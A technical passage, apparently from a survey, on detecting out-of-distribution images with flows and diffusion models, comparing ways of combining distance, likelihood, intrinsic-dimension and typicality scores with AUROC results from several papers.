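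Setting the threshold on held-out calibration data keeps the false-alarm rate correct, but it doesn't correct errors in the scale, which make the detector worse at catching some outliers. A σ² that is too small still gives the distance too much weight, and percentile ranks based on training scores still push many ordinary inliers to the top of the scale.

It is cleanest to use three separate sets of inliers: one to train the model, one to estimate σ² or the standard deviations, and one to set the threshold. Using the same held-out data for the scale and the threshold breaks the exact guarantee, because the score then depends on the calibration inputs but not on the new input. The effect should be small with one or two fitted scales and 1,000 inliers, but it could be considerable if someone tries many scores on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best.

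### Drift and dependent data

The ranking argument is valid only if the new inlier and the calibration inliers are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) also states its results on conformal p-values under an exchangeability condition. Successive video frames violate exchangeability because each resembles the one before, and so do images from a camera that gets dirtier over time.

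*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) faces the first problem when checking the predictions of a learned world model. Each predicted step depends on all earlier states and actions, so individual steps are not exchangeable. The paper therefore calibrates on whole trajectories and assumes only that the trajectories are exchangeable with one another. This means a calibration set of 1,000 steps from ten trajectories counts as only ten examples.

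Slow drift is harder to handle, and a distance term with many dimensions is especially sensitive to it. In the flat example, suppose the noise variance rises by 5% after calibration, a change nobody would notice by looking at the images. The distance term rises by 76 nats on average, or about two of its standard deviations, and with the likelihood-based weight the false-alarm rate goes from 5% to about 60%. Whether these alarms are wrong depends on the purpose, since the distribution has changed, but they would be of little use to someone looking for unfamiliar objects.

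Recalibrating on recent data restores the false-alarm rate only if the recent data are inliers. Suppose the threshold is set at the 50th highest of 1,000 recent scores, to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the 20 highest scores belong to outliers, the threshold is only the 30th highest inlier score. The false-alarm rate then falls to about 3%, and the detector misses more outliers. If outliers become common, they can raise the threshold enough for the detector to accept most of them. Someone therefore has to check at least a sample of the inputs before they enter the calibration set.

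## Combining the measurements without a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, one term can compensate for the other, so a high enough likelihood offsets a large distance from the manifold. The likelihood paradox can therefore make the sum fail even when the distance term works. Other ways of combining the terms limit or prevent this compensation.

### Acceptance regions

Suppose the distance term a and the likelihood term b are z-scores that are independent and standard normal among inliers. Each rule accepts a region of the (a, b) plane. The limits below are set so that each rule wrongly flags 5% of inliers.

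| Rule | Accepts an input if | Accepted region |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b < 2.33 | everything below a diagonal line |
| Two thresholds | a < 1.95 and b < 1.95 | everything below and to the left of a corner |
| Maximum | max(a, b) < 1.95 | the same corner |
| Joint density | a² + b² < 5.99 | a disc around the average inlier |

The joint density is the density of the pair (a, b) among inliers, and the rule flags pairs where this density is low. Four inputs show how the regions differ.

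| Input | a | b | Sum | Two thresholds or maximum | Joint density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat far, average likelihood | 2.2 | 0 | accepts | flags | accepts |
| Moderately unusual on both | 1.8 | 1.8 | flags | accepts | flags |
| Very far, very high likelihood | 4 | −3 | accepts | flags | flags |
| Average distance, extremely high likelihood | 0 | −4 | accepts | accepts | flags |

The last input resembles a house number scored by a flow trained on CIFAR-10. Only the joint density flags it, because the other rules treat a low NLL as a sign of an inlier. However, the disc also flags inliers that are unusually close to the manifold or unusually probable, and these use up part of the permitted 5%. No rule flags outliers with average values of both terms.

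### High density with little probability

Kamkari and colleagues use two thresholds, but they pair the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension (LID) instead of distance. LID is the number of directions in which the model spreads probability around a point. They accept an input only if its likelihood and LID are both high.

LID does not measure how far an input lies from the manifold. For the earlier line in the plane, a perfect linear flow maps noise (u, v) to the point (2u, 0.1v). It scales one direction by 2 and the other by 0.1 at every point, so a cut-off between these values always gives an LID of 1. The point (0, 0.5), far off the line, therefore has the same LID as an inlier, and a detector can flag it only by its low likelihood.

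The reason for using LID comes from a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The large component holds a share 1 − δ of the probability and has standard deviations σ, σ and ε, with ε tiny, so it is a thin sheet. The small component lies far away, holds the remaining share δ, and has standard deviations ε, σ and ε, so it is a thin thread. Their densities at the centre are

(1 − δ)/((2π)^(3/2) σ²ε) for the sheet and δ/((2π)^(3/2) σε²) for the thread.

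The thread's density is therefore about δσ/ε times the sheet's. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻³, the density is 1,000 times higher on the thread, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from it.

Each further direction that the outliers lack multiplies the ratio by σ/ε, so the effect can be far larger in images. If the outliers lack 100 directions and σ/ε is only 2, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The model could then give the outliers a total probability of 10⁻²⁰, so that it almost never generates one, and their density would still be about ten billion times that of the inliers.

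This also explains why the paradox does not occur in reverse. Outliers that vary in more directions than the inliers would occupy a large volume, so a high density there would add up to a considerable probability, and the model would generate such images. The earlier argument from entropy is similar, but entropy describes a whole distribution, whereas a detector can estimate LID for a single input.

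The mixture shows that such a spike in density is possible, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one on images the model has never seen. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier findings that convolutional architectures respond mainly to fine local detail and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which simple images share. For diffusion models, they know of no conclusive explanation.

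They also compared outliers with images that the models had generated. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.014 for separating generated images from house numbers, and the two-threshold rule raised this to 0.950. Generated images follow the model's distribution by construction, so a mismatch between the model and its training data cannot explain likelihood's low AUROC.

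### Estimating the local intrinsic dimension

For a flow, the LID is the number of singular values above a cut-off τ in the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. Without the cut-off, the LID of every 32×32 colour image would be 3,072, because an invertible map always has full rank.

To estimate the LID with a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues adapted an existing method. They make more than D slightly noisy copies of the image and, for each one, record the network's estimate of the gradient of the log-density. Close to a manifold, these gradients point back towards it, at right angles to its surface. The number of independent directions among them is therefore the number of off-manifold directions, and subtracting it from D gives the LID.

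The method sets τ using only inliers. It estimates the average dimension by applying principal component analysis to small neighbourhoods of training images, then adjusts τ until the model's average LID on 80 training images matches that estimate. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, this gave an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.730 for τ fixed at 10⁻¹⁰. On images, the diffusion-based LID estimates differ greatly from those of established estimators, but a threshold rule depends only on how the estimates rank the images.

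For flows the method needs the full matrix of derivatives. Bomatter and colleagues consider this computationally prohibitive for modern flow-matching models.

### What the second threshold adds

The table gives AUROCs for each measurement alone and for the pair.

| Inliers vs outliers | Flow: likelihood | Flow: LID | Flow: both | Diffusion: likelihood | Diffusion: LID | Diffusion: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
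| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | not given | 0.655 | 0.360 | not given | 0.648 |

Wherever Kamkari and colleagues report results for LID alone, combining LID with likelihood does exactly as well as the better of the two measurements. This is largely because of how they compute the AUROC. Varying one threshold traces a single curve of detections against false alarms, but varying two gives a cloud of points. They try up to 500,000 pairs of thresholds and, for each false-alarm rate, keep the pair that detects the most outliers.

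That choice requires labelled outliers, which are not available when the detector is deployed. It also practically guarantees that the two measurements together do at least as well as the better one alone, because the other has no effect if its threshold is low enough to accept every input. The competing methods have only one threshold, so they lack this advantage.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice could matter. If the LIDs of inliers and outliers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.936 would mean detecting 69% of outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. Someone who does not know which outliers to expect might allow each measurement a 2.5% false-alarm rate. LID would then detect 58% of outliers, and likelihood would add almost nothing for house numbers. So the rule would still work, but less well than its AUROC suggests.

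Favourable thresholds do not explain the whole gain. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced LID with the size of the gradient of the log-density and chose the thresholds in the same way, the flow's AUROC was only 0.722 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.516 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. LID therefore adds information about simple outliers. It helps much less when the outliers are about as complex as the inliers. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers for CIFAR-10, it raised the flow's AUROC only from 0.521 to 0.562.

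### The typical set

Another way to deal with suspiciously high likelihoods is to ask whether an input's likelihood is ordinary. If H is the entropy of the data, which is the average NLL under the true density, the typical set of a density q contains the inputs for which

|−log q(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some small ε. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this form, in which q may be a learned model. A typicality test takes the left-hand side as its score, with the average NLL of the training data as an estimate of H. It flags inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable.

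Nearly all samples from a D-dimensional standard Gaussian land in a thin shell with a radius of about √D, called the typical set. In 3,072 dimensions, the radius is about 55.4, and sample lengths have a standard deviation of only 0.7. Since a flow maps inliers to Gaussian noise, a detector can also test whether the length r of an input's latent code is close to √D.

The length of a latent code gives little information about its 3,072 individual numbers. Osada and colleagues give the example of the vector (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has a typical length for five dimensions even though its first number is a rare value. They also studied images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a classifier, and found that one part of the latent code was longer than usual and another part slightly shorter, so the total length looked normal.

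Kamkari and colleagues dispute explanations of the likelihood paradox based on typicality because these assume that inliers and outliers overlap. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Why an invertible network has inversion error

Penalized reconstruction error, a detector by Osada and colleagues, combines typicality with the rounding errors from inverting a flow. The inverse can magnify these errors, so they can be large.

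One common type of layer leaves half of its inputs unchanged and turns each remaining number b into h = sb + t, where s and t depend on the unchanged half. The inverse recovers b as (h − t)/s. If s = 10⁻⁶ and t = 1, rounding h to single precision can change it by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, because neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Dividing by s turns this into an error of up to 0.06 in b, or about 15 grey levels if b is a pixel value between 0 and 1.

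Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, found that common architectures are prone to this problem, sometimes so badly that the change-of-variables formula no longer applies. For a flow T, their bound is

‖x − T⁻¹(T(x))‖ ≤ L‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖,

where δ_z and δ_x are the rounding errors of the forward and inverse passes, and L is the largest factor by which T⁻¹ stretches small distances near the code of x.

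L can become large because Gaussian noise fills one connected region without holes, while data may form separate clusters or surround a gap. An invertible flow cannot split the noise or open a hole in it, so it has to stretch parts of it greatly, as the decoder did in the gap between two clusters. Osada and colleagues argue that L is also large just off the manifold, where the density drops abruptly. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so a large L allows a large error but doesn't guarantee it.

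This argument does not apply to inputs far from the manifold, because the density there is nearly constant. For these inputs, Osada and colleagues suggest that the tiny probabilities of atypical codes cause rounding errors. That explanation is doubtful, because inverting a flow does not involve computing the probability of the code.

The error also depends on the architecture. Kamkari and colleagues trained flows with spline-based layers instead, partly because these flows reconstructed the outliers fully. A numerically better flow can therefore remove the signal this detector relies on.

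### Penalized reconstruction error

The penalty is the shift of the latent code described earlier, λ((r − √D)/√D)². It pulls an atypical code towards the shell, so the reconstruction no longer matches the input. With λ = 50, an inlier whose code is one standard deviation longer than average shifts by about 0.008. On CIFAR-10, the codes of images altered by the stronger version of the PGD attack had a median length of 63.87, which gives a shift of about 1.2. In Osada and colleagues' experiments, the reconstruction error grew in proportion to the shift, regardless of the direction in which the code moved.

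| Inliers | Sets of outliers | Length of the code | Inversion error | Inversion error with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.974 |
| ImageNet | 7 | not given | 0.956 | 0.959 |

These are average AUROCs. The penalty matters most on TinyImageNet, where the inversion error did little better than guessing on photographs of rooms and towers and slightly worse than guessing on faces, but the codes of these images had unusual lengths. On every TinyImageNet outlier set, the penalized error's AUROC either exceeded that of the better of its two component measurements or fell at most about 0.02 below it. In practice, the penalized error behaves much like a rule that flags an input when either measurement is unusual, although it produces a single number.

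The inversion error was better than the length of the code at detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. On the Carlini–Wagner attacks, the inversion error alone had AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.961, while the length of the code was hardly better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.511 and 0.577. Across all four attacks, the penalized error had AUROCs between 0.922 and 0.999 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.924 and 1.000 on TinyImageNet. But these attacks were designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector might look for altered images that lie on the manifold and have typical codes.

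The averages include the two sets of outliers that Osada and colleagues used to choose λ, the faces and the images from the weaker PGD attack. Without those two sets, the penalty still raises the average from 0.955 to 0.970 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.824 to 0.979 on TinyImageNet, so the gain is not confined to the outliers used for tuning. They did not test CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

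### Combining p-values with Fisher's method

The penalty is specific to flows. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, combine two tests that work with any differentiable generative model. One is the typicality test. The other is Rao's score test, where "score" means the gradient g of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. The statistic is

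gᵀI⁻¹g,

where the Fisher information matrix I describes how much the gradient varies when inputs come from the model itself. It is large if the input would pull the parameters strongly away from their trained values. Since I is far too large to invert for a neural network, they use a diagonal approximation estimated from training data.

Held-out inliers turn each statistic into a p-value, and Fisher's method combines the two:

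X² = −2(log p₁ + log p₂).

If the p-values are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom among inliers. A 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to X² = 9.49, so the rule flags an input when the product p₁p₂ is below 0.0087. It therefore flags an input with two p-values of 0.04, though neither is very striking alone, and an input with one p-value of 0.008, whatever the other is.

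Fisher's method would work equally well with p-values for distance and likelihood. It would flag the first three inputs in the earlier table but accept the fourth, because its high likelihood gives a p-value close to 1. It would also flag the fourth if the NLL were replaced with its typicality statistic.

Bergamin and colleagues use a Gaussian example to show that their score-statistic and typicality tests complement each other. The inliers are standard normal in D dimensions, and the model's only parameters are the means. An outlier at the exact centre has a score statistic of zero, so that test misses it, but the typicality test flags it easily when D is large. The reverse happens with two outliers drawn from the same Gaussian restricted to positive values. The typicality test misses them because their lengths match those of inliers, but their score statistic is about 3.3D, instead of the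 2D expected for two inliers, because they point in similar directions.

The reverse case needs two inputs from the same source. For one input, the score statistic in this example is r² and the typicality statistic is |r² − D|/2, so both depend only on the input's length r. The example therefore does not show that the score test adds anything for single inputs. The experiments provide better evidence, and they include a check on one model in which X² closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution.

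### A density over several statistics

Fisher's method requires knowing in advance whether high or low values of each statistic are suspicious. Density of states estimation (DoSE; Morningstar et al.) avoids this by estimating how common each value is among inliers. It fits a kernel density estimate to each statistic, which places a small bump at every training value and adds up the bumps. The score is the sum of the log-densities, and a low score indicates an outlier. This is the joint-density rule introduced at the start, but it assumes that the statistics are independent.

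Morningstar and colleagues motivate the method with a bound on how often inliers fall outside the typical set of q:

P(x is not typical) · ε² ≤ KL(p‖q)² + Var(log q(x)).

Here p is the true density, and the variance is taken over inliers. Maximum-likelihood training reduces the KL divergence but does not account for the variance, so a well-fitted model can still make a poor typicality test. The bound could in principle identify the best statistic, but several statistics gave indistinguishable values, and Morningstar and colleagues combined them.

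For flows, DoSE uses the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent code and the log-determinant. These three statistics cannot be independent, because the first is the sum of the other two. Adding the log-densities of the three statistics therefore counts some of the evidence more than once. Morningstar and colleagues also offer a version that models the statistics jointly with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the inliers and does not assume independence.

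Bergamin and colleagues applied both Fisher's method and kernel densities to their two statistics. The table gives AUROCs for single inputs. PixelCNN++ is a later version of PixelCNN.

| Inliers vs outliers | Model | Typicality | Score test | Fisher's method | Kernel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | PixelCNN++ | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | Glow | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
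| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Glow | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Glow | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

On each of the first two dataset pairs, Fisher's method beat the better single test for three of the five trained models. It did worse than the better test when the other performed close to chance, as typicality did for Glow on Fashion-MNIST, because an uninformative p-value adds noise to the sum. The result also depended on training details. Another Glow model, trained with a different optimiser but with a similar likelihood, had a typicality AUROC of 0.699 instead of 0.481.

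When PixelCNN++ was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the length of the gradient without the Fisher information beat Fisher's method by a wide margin, with AUROCs of about 0.8. But it failed badly when the model was trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10.

### Testing the latent code as a sample of noise

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed a test that uses the whole latent code instead of its length or likelihood. A continuous flow should turn an inlier into 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, so a single image provides a large enough sample for classical goodness-of-fit tests.

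Signal in the Noise uses two tests. The Anderson–Darling test sorts the numbers and compares their distribution with the normal curve, giving extra weight to the tails. Given enough numbers, it would detect repeated values like the four zeros in (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0). The other test detects patterns in the arrangement of the numbers. It computes the strength of each spatial frequency in the code and divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The ratio is about 1 for pure noise, and regular patterns such as a checkerboard raise it.

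The maximum rule converts each statistic to its quantile among held-out inliers and uses the larger quantile as the score. When Bomatter and colleagues combined the same two statistics with kernel densities, the AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.915 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.671 to 0.615 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It evidently helps to know whether high or low values of a statistic are suspicious. Because of the likelihood paradox, either can be suspicious for the ordinary NLL, so the maximum rule would need a two-sided version of it.

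| Inliers vs outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

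A rule based on typical values can do worse than guessing, as the results for CelebA with a model trained on CIFAR-10 show. The likelihoods of the faces overlap with those of the inliers but vary less, so faces are more often close to the average than inliers are. In the earlier picture, these outliers cluster at the centre of the disc. DoSE makes the opposite mistake with some CIFAR-10 images that have extremely high likelihoods, flagging them as outliers. In the comparison with SVHN, most of the 150 images it ranked as most unusual were inliers.

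Signal in the Noise also has difficulty with plain backgrounds, because the flow leaves large uniform patches visible in the latent code, even for inliers, and the Anderson–Darling test flags these patches. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 types of artificial corruption, the method's average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for likelihood. Its lowest AUROC was 0.60, on changes of contrast, where DoSE reached 0.70. On added Gaussian noise, likelihood alone was almost perfect, while Signal in the Noise reached 0.91.

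Comparing these results with those of other papers is risky, especially for CelebA. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, the penalized reconstruction error reached 0.936 on faces, far above the 0.671 here and the 0.655 for likelihood with LID, but each group prepared the images differently. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC on this pair fell from 0.999 to 0.502 when its developers shrank the faces instead of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images. Enlarging blurs images, and the detector had apparently learned to recognise the blur.

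Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use many likelihoods instead of one, recording them at nodes of a model that each cover a different group of variables. Their test compares the averages of these likelihoods over a batch with the values the model predicts, so it can detect that a batch has shifted but does not classify single inputs.

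## When a combined score separates inliers from outliers

Each input can be represented as a point in a plot, with its distance term on one axis and its likelihood term on the other. A detector that uses only these two terms cannot distinguish between inputs at the same point. Whether a combined score works depends on where the outliers fall in this plot relative to the inliers.

### Outliers that score low on both terms

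In a weighted sum with a positive λ, raising either term raises the score. Similarly, raising a term never makes an input look more ordinary under the maximum, a pair of upper thresholds or Fisher's method. Suppose an inlier has a distance term of 2 and a likelihood term of 3, while an outlier has 1 and 2. Any of these rules that accepts the inlier also accepts the outlier, whatever the positive value of λ.

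The same argument limits the AUROC. An outlier can score higher than an inlier only if it is higher on at least one of the terms, so the combined AUROC is at most the sum of the two terms' own AUROCs. This limit matters only when the sum is below 1, as it is when both terms tend to score outliers below inliers. In the comparison by Graham and colleagues, Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.061 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and an autoencoder's reconstruction error had 0.032, so a rule of this kind that combined the two could reach at most 0.093.

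*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) gives another example, a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. With SVHN as the outliers, the VAE's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.193 and the Mahalanobis distance of its latent code had an AUROC of 0.279. Any increasing combination of the two therefore has an AUROC of at most 0.472, the sum of their AUROCs, which is worse than guessing. With handwritten digits as the outliers, the limit is 0.035.

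This limit doesn't apply to rules that also flag unusually low values, such as the typicality test. Dual thresholds on likelihood and local intrinsic dimension are another example, since they flag a low dimension. But these rules also fail if the outliers' values on both terms are in the middle of the inliers' values.

### Two Gaussian terms

A simple model shows how much the weights matter. Let t₁ be the distance term and t₂ the likelihood term, both scaled so that inliers have mean 0 and variance 1. For outliers, t₁ has mean a and t₂ has mean b, both with variance 1. Within each group, the two terms are Gaussian and independent.

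The score is w₁t₁ + w₂t₂. Subtract a random inlier's score from a random outlier's. The difference is Gaussian with mean w₁a + w₂b and variance 2(w₁² + w₂²), and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ((w₁a + w₂b)/√(2(w₁² + w₂²))),

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Apart from the factor √2, the fraction is the length of the projection of (a, b) onto the direction (w₁, w₂). It is largest when the two point the same way, so the best weight ratio is w₁ : w₂ = a : b, and the best AUROC is Φ(√((a² + b²)/2)).

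| Shifts (a, b) | Distance alone | Equal weights | Best weights | AUROC with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.921 | 0.977 | 1 : 1 | 0.977 |
| (2, 1) | 0.921 | 0.933 | 2 : 1 | 0.943 |
| (2, 0) | 0.921 | 0.841 | 1 : 0 | 0.921 |
| (2, −2) | 0.921 | 0.500 | 1 : −1 | 0.977 |

With shifts of (2, 0), the likelihood adds only noise, and equal weights cut the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.841. The last row shows the likelihood paradox in its simplest form, where the outliers lie far from the manifold but have a higher likelihood than the inliers, and the two effects cancel exactly. With a negative weight on the likelihood term, the higher likelihood would help identify these outliers, but the same weights would give an AUROC of 0.5 for outliers with shifts of (2, 2).

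The model also shows why a sum can be worth using even though it is rarely the best score for any one kind of outlier. A sum with equal weights reaches 0.841 for shifts of both (2, 0) and (0, 2), while distance alone reaches 0.921 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Someone who does not know which shift to expect can use the sum instead of distance alone, losing 0.080 in the first case and gaining 0.341 in the second.

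### Correlated terms

Now suppose the terms have correlation ρ within each group. The variance of the difference becomes 2(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂), and the best weights are proportional to a − ρb and b − ρa.

A positive correlation between the two terms usually makes their sum less useful, because the second term partly repeats the first. With shifts of (2, 2) and equal weights, the AUROC falls from 0.977 at ρ = 0 to 0.949 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.927 at ρ = 0.9, which is hardly better than one term alone.

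The results of Abati and colleagues fit this pattern. If their latent NLL and reconstruction error were independent, the model would predict an AUROC of 0.985 for an equally weighted sum on MNIST and 0.784 on the ShanghaiTech videos. They reported 0.975 and 0.725. Correlations between the two scores of about 0.24 on MNIST and 0.73 on ShanghaiTech would explain the lower values. These are rough estimates, since real scores are not Gaussian and the MNIST figures are averages over ten digits.

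Correlation can also make a term useful even if it cannot detect outliers by itself. With shifts of (2, 0) and ρ = 0.5, the best combination subtracts half of the second term from the first. This removes variation that the terms share and raises the AUROC from 0.921 to 0.949, whereas adding the terms with equal weights lowers it to 0.793. This effect may partly explain why the complexity term works. Detailed images have both a high NLL and a large compressed size, so subtracting the size removes variation that has little to do with whether an image is an outlier.

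### The best score is a likelihood ratio

If the outliers had a known density q, and the inliers a known density p, there would be no need to search for a good combination. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, states that the ratio q(x)/p(x) detects the most outliers at every false-alarm rate. In the model with two independent Gaussian terms, the logarithm of the ratio is

log(q/p) = a t₁ + b t₂ − (a² + b²)/2.

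This is the weighted sum with the best weights, so choosing a weight ratio amounts to guessing the ratio of the outliers' shifts.

The original score, in terms of the input itself, relies on a similar guess about outliers. If p is the exact ambient density and the outlier density is proportional to exp(λ‖x − x̂‖²), then NLL(x) + λ‖x − x̂‖² is, up to a constant, the log-ratio of the outlier density to p. (Pixel values have a limited range, so this outlier density can integrate to 1.) With λ = 0, the outliers are spread evenly over the input space. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) attributes this reading of density scores to Bishop. With λ = 50, the outlier density half a unit from the manifold is e^12.5, or about 270,000, times the outlier density on it.

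For flat data, the on-manifold NLL plus the distance with weight 1/(2σ²) equals the ambient NLL. This sum is therefore the best score for detecting evenly spread outliers, nearly all of which would look like static. Photographs of house numbers don't look like static, so this weight is not guaranteed to be the best for detecting them, even though it is derived exactly.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make this their main criticism of density scores. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier depends on q(x)/p(x), and p(x) alone does not determine this ratio. In their example, inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with variance 1 and an adjustable mean μ. The formulas above extend to this case and give the following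 AUROCs for the model's NLL:

| Model mean μ | Outliers at 2 | Outliers at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the exact density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| −∞ | 0.921 | 0.079 |

Moving the model away from the inliers improves detection of outliers on one side, because the model's NLL then increases steadily from left to right, as the likelihood ratio does. Li and colleagues report only the first kind of outlier. The last column shows how much detection worsens when the outliers are on the other side, and suggests that the exact density is a reasonable choice for someone who knows nothing about the outliers.

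In trained models, a worse fit to the inliers can also come with better detection. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The fit to inliers got worse, while detection steadily improved. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, used a trained Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. With CelebA faces as the outliers, the second model had an AUROC of 0.98 and the true density 0.96, even though the second model fit the inliers worse (3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45).

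### Outliers that no rule can detect

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, outside degenerate cases, every score has some outlier distribution on which it does no better than guessing. A score reduces an input to one number, so many different inliers share each value. An outlier distribution can include only some of these inliers without changing how often each value occurs.

Density can fail to separate outliers that another detector could partly separate. For example, suppose the inliers come from a standard Gaussian in the plane. Outliers are created by flipping the sign of a point's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have opposite signs, which puts every outlier in the upper right or lower left quarter of the plane. The flip doesn't change a point's distance from the centre, so its density stays the same, and scoring points by density gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector designed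 for these outliers would flag every point in those two quarters and reach 0.75.

Distance and likelihood together can still fail to separate outliers from inliers. On the semicircle, the likelihood is the same at equal angles to the left and right of the top. If outliers come only from the right half, with the same scatter around it as inliers, both terms have the same distribution for outliers as for inliers, so no rule based only on these terms can detect the outliers.

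These examples are artificial, and few people would want a detector to reject a point on the right half of the semicircle. In practice, the theorem means that no method can detect outliers in general without some assumption about them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing scores is useful only after researchers specify which outlier distributions count.

### Density depends on the coordinates

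Le Lan and Dinh raise a different objection, which applies even to a perfect density model. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, the result of anomaly detection should not depend on how the data are encoded. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an object, so it should not turn an inlier into an outlier. But density does depend on the encoding, because it falls where the new coordinates stretch space and rises where they compress it.

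For example, suppose the natural logarithm of a sensor's light reading follows a standard normal distribution. The table compares readings of 1 and 0.37, whose logarithms are 0 and about −1.

| Reading | NLL of the logarithm | NLL of the reading itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.37 | 1.42 | 0.42 |

The darker reading is less ordinary on one scale and more ordinary on the other, though both densities are exact.

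Le Lan and Dinh prove that such changes can be arbitrarily large. If the data have a positive density p on a convex region, a continuous invertible map can give every point x the density s(x), for any continuous s that stays above some positive number. The map changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p/s along that coordinate. Choosing s = 1 makes the density constant, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can rank points. A second theorem covers models that map data to a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. In two or more dimensions, a map can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged.

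The paper's visual example is an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one pixel in 1,001 is white and stands out immediately. (The paper prints this share as 1001⁻³, but its densities agree only with 1/1001.) There are about 1,000 times as many black pixels as white ones, but they are spread over 1,000 times the volume of colour space, so both have the same density. A density score flags an even rarer dark grey instead of the white, although the grey is almost invisible among the black pixels.

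The distance term also depends on the coordinates, in one respect more strongly than the likelihood does. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 changes the density by the same factor everywhere, so the ranking by ambient NLL does not change. But the rescaling makes errors in that coordinate count 100 times as much in the squared distance, and it can change which point of the manifold is nearest.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem because the stretching factor cancels. But as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, using a ratio requires an explicit guess about how outliers are distributed. Their argument therefore leads to the same requirement as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which is that a distribution for outliers must be specified.

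### Whether inliers and outliers overlap

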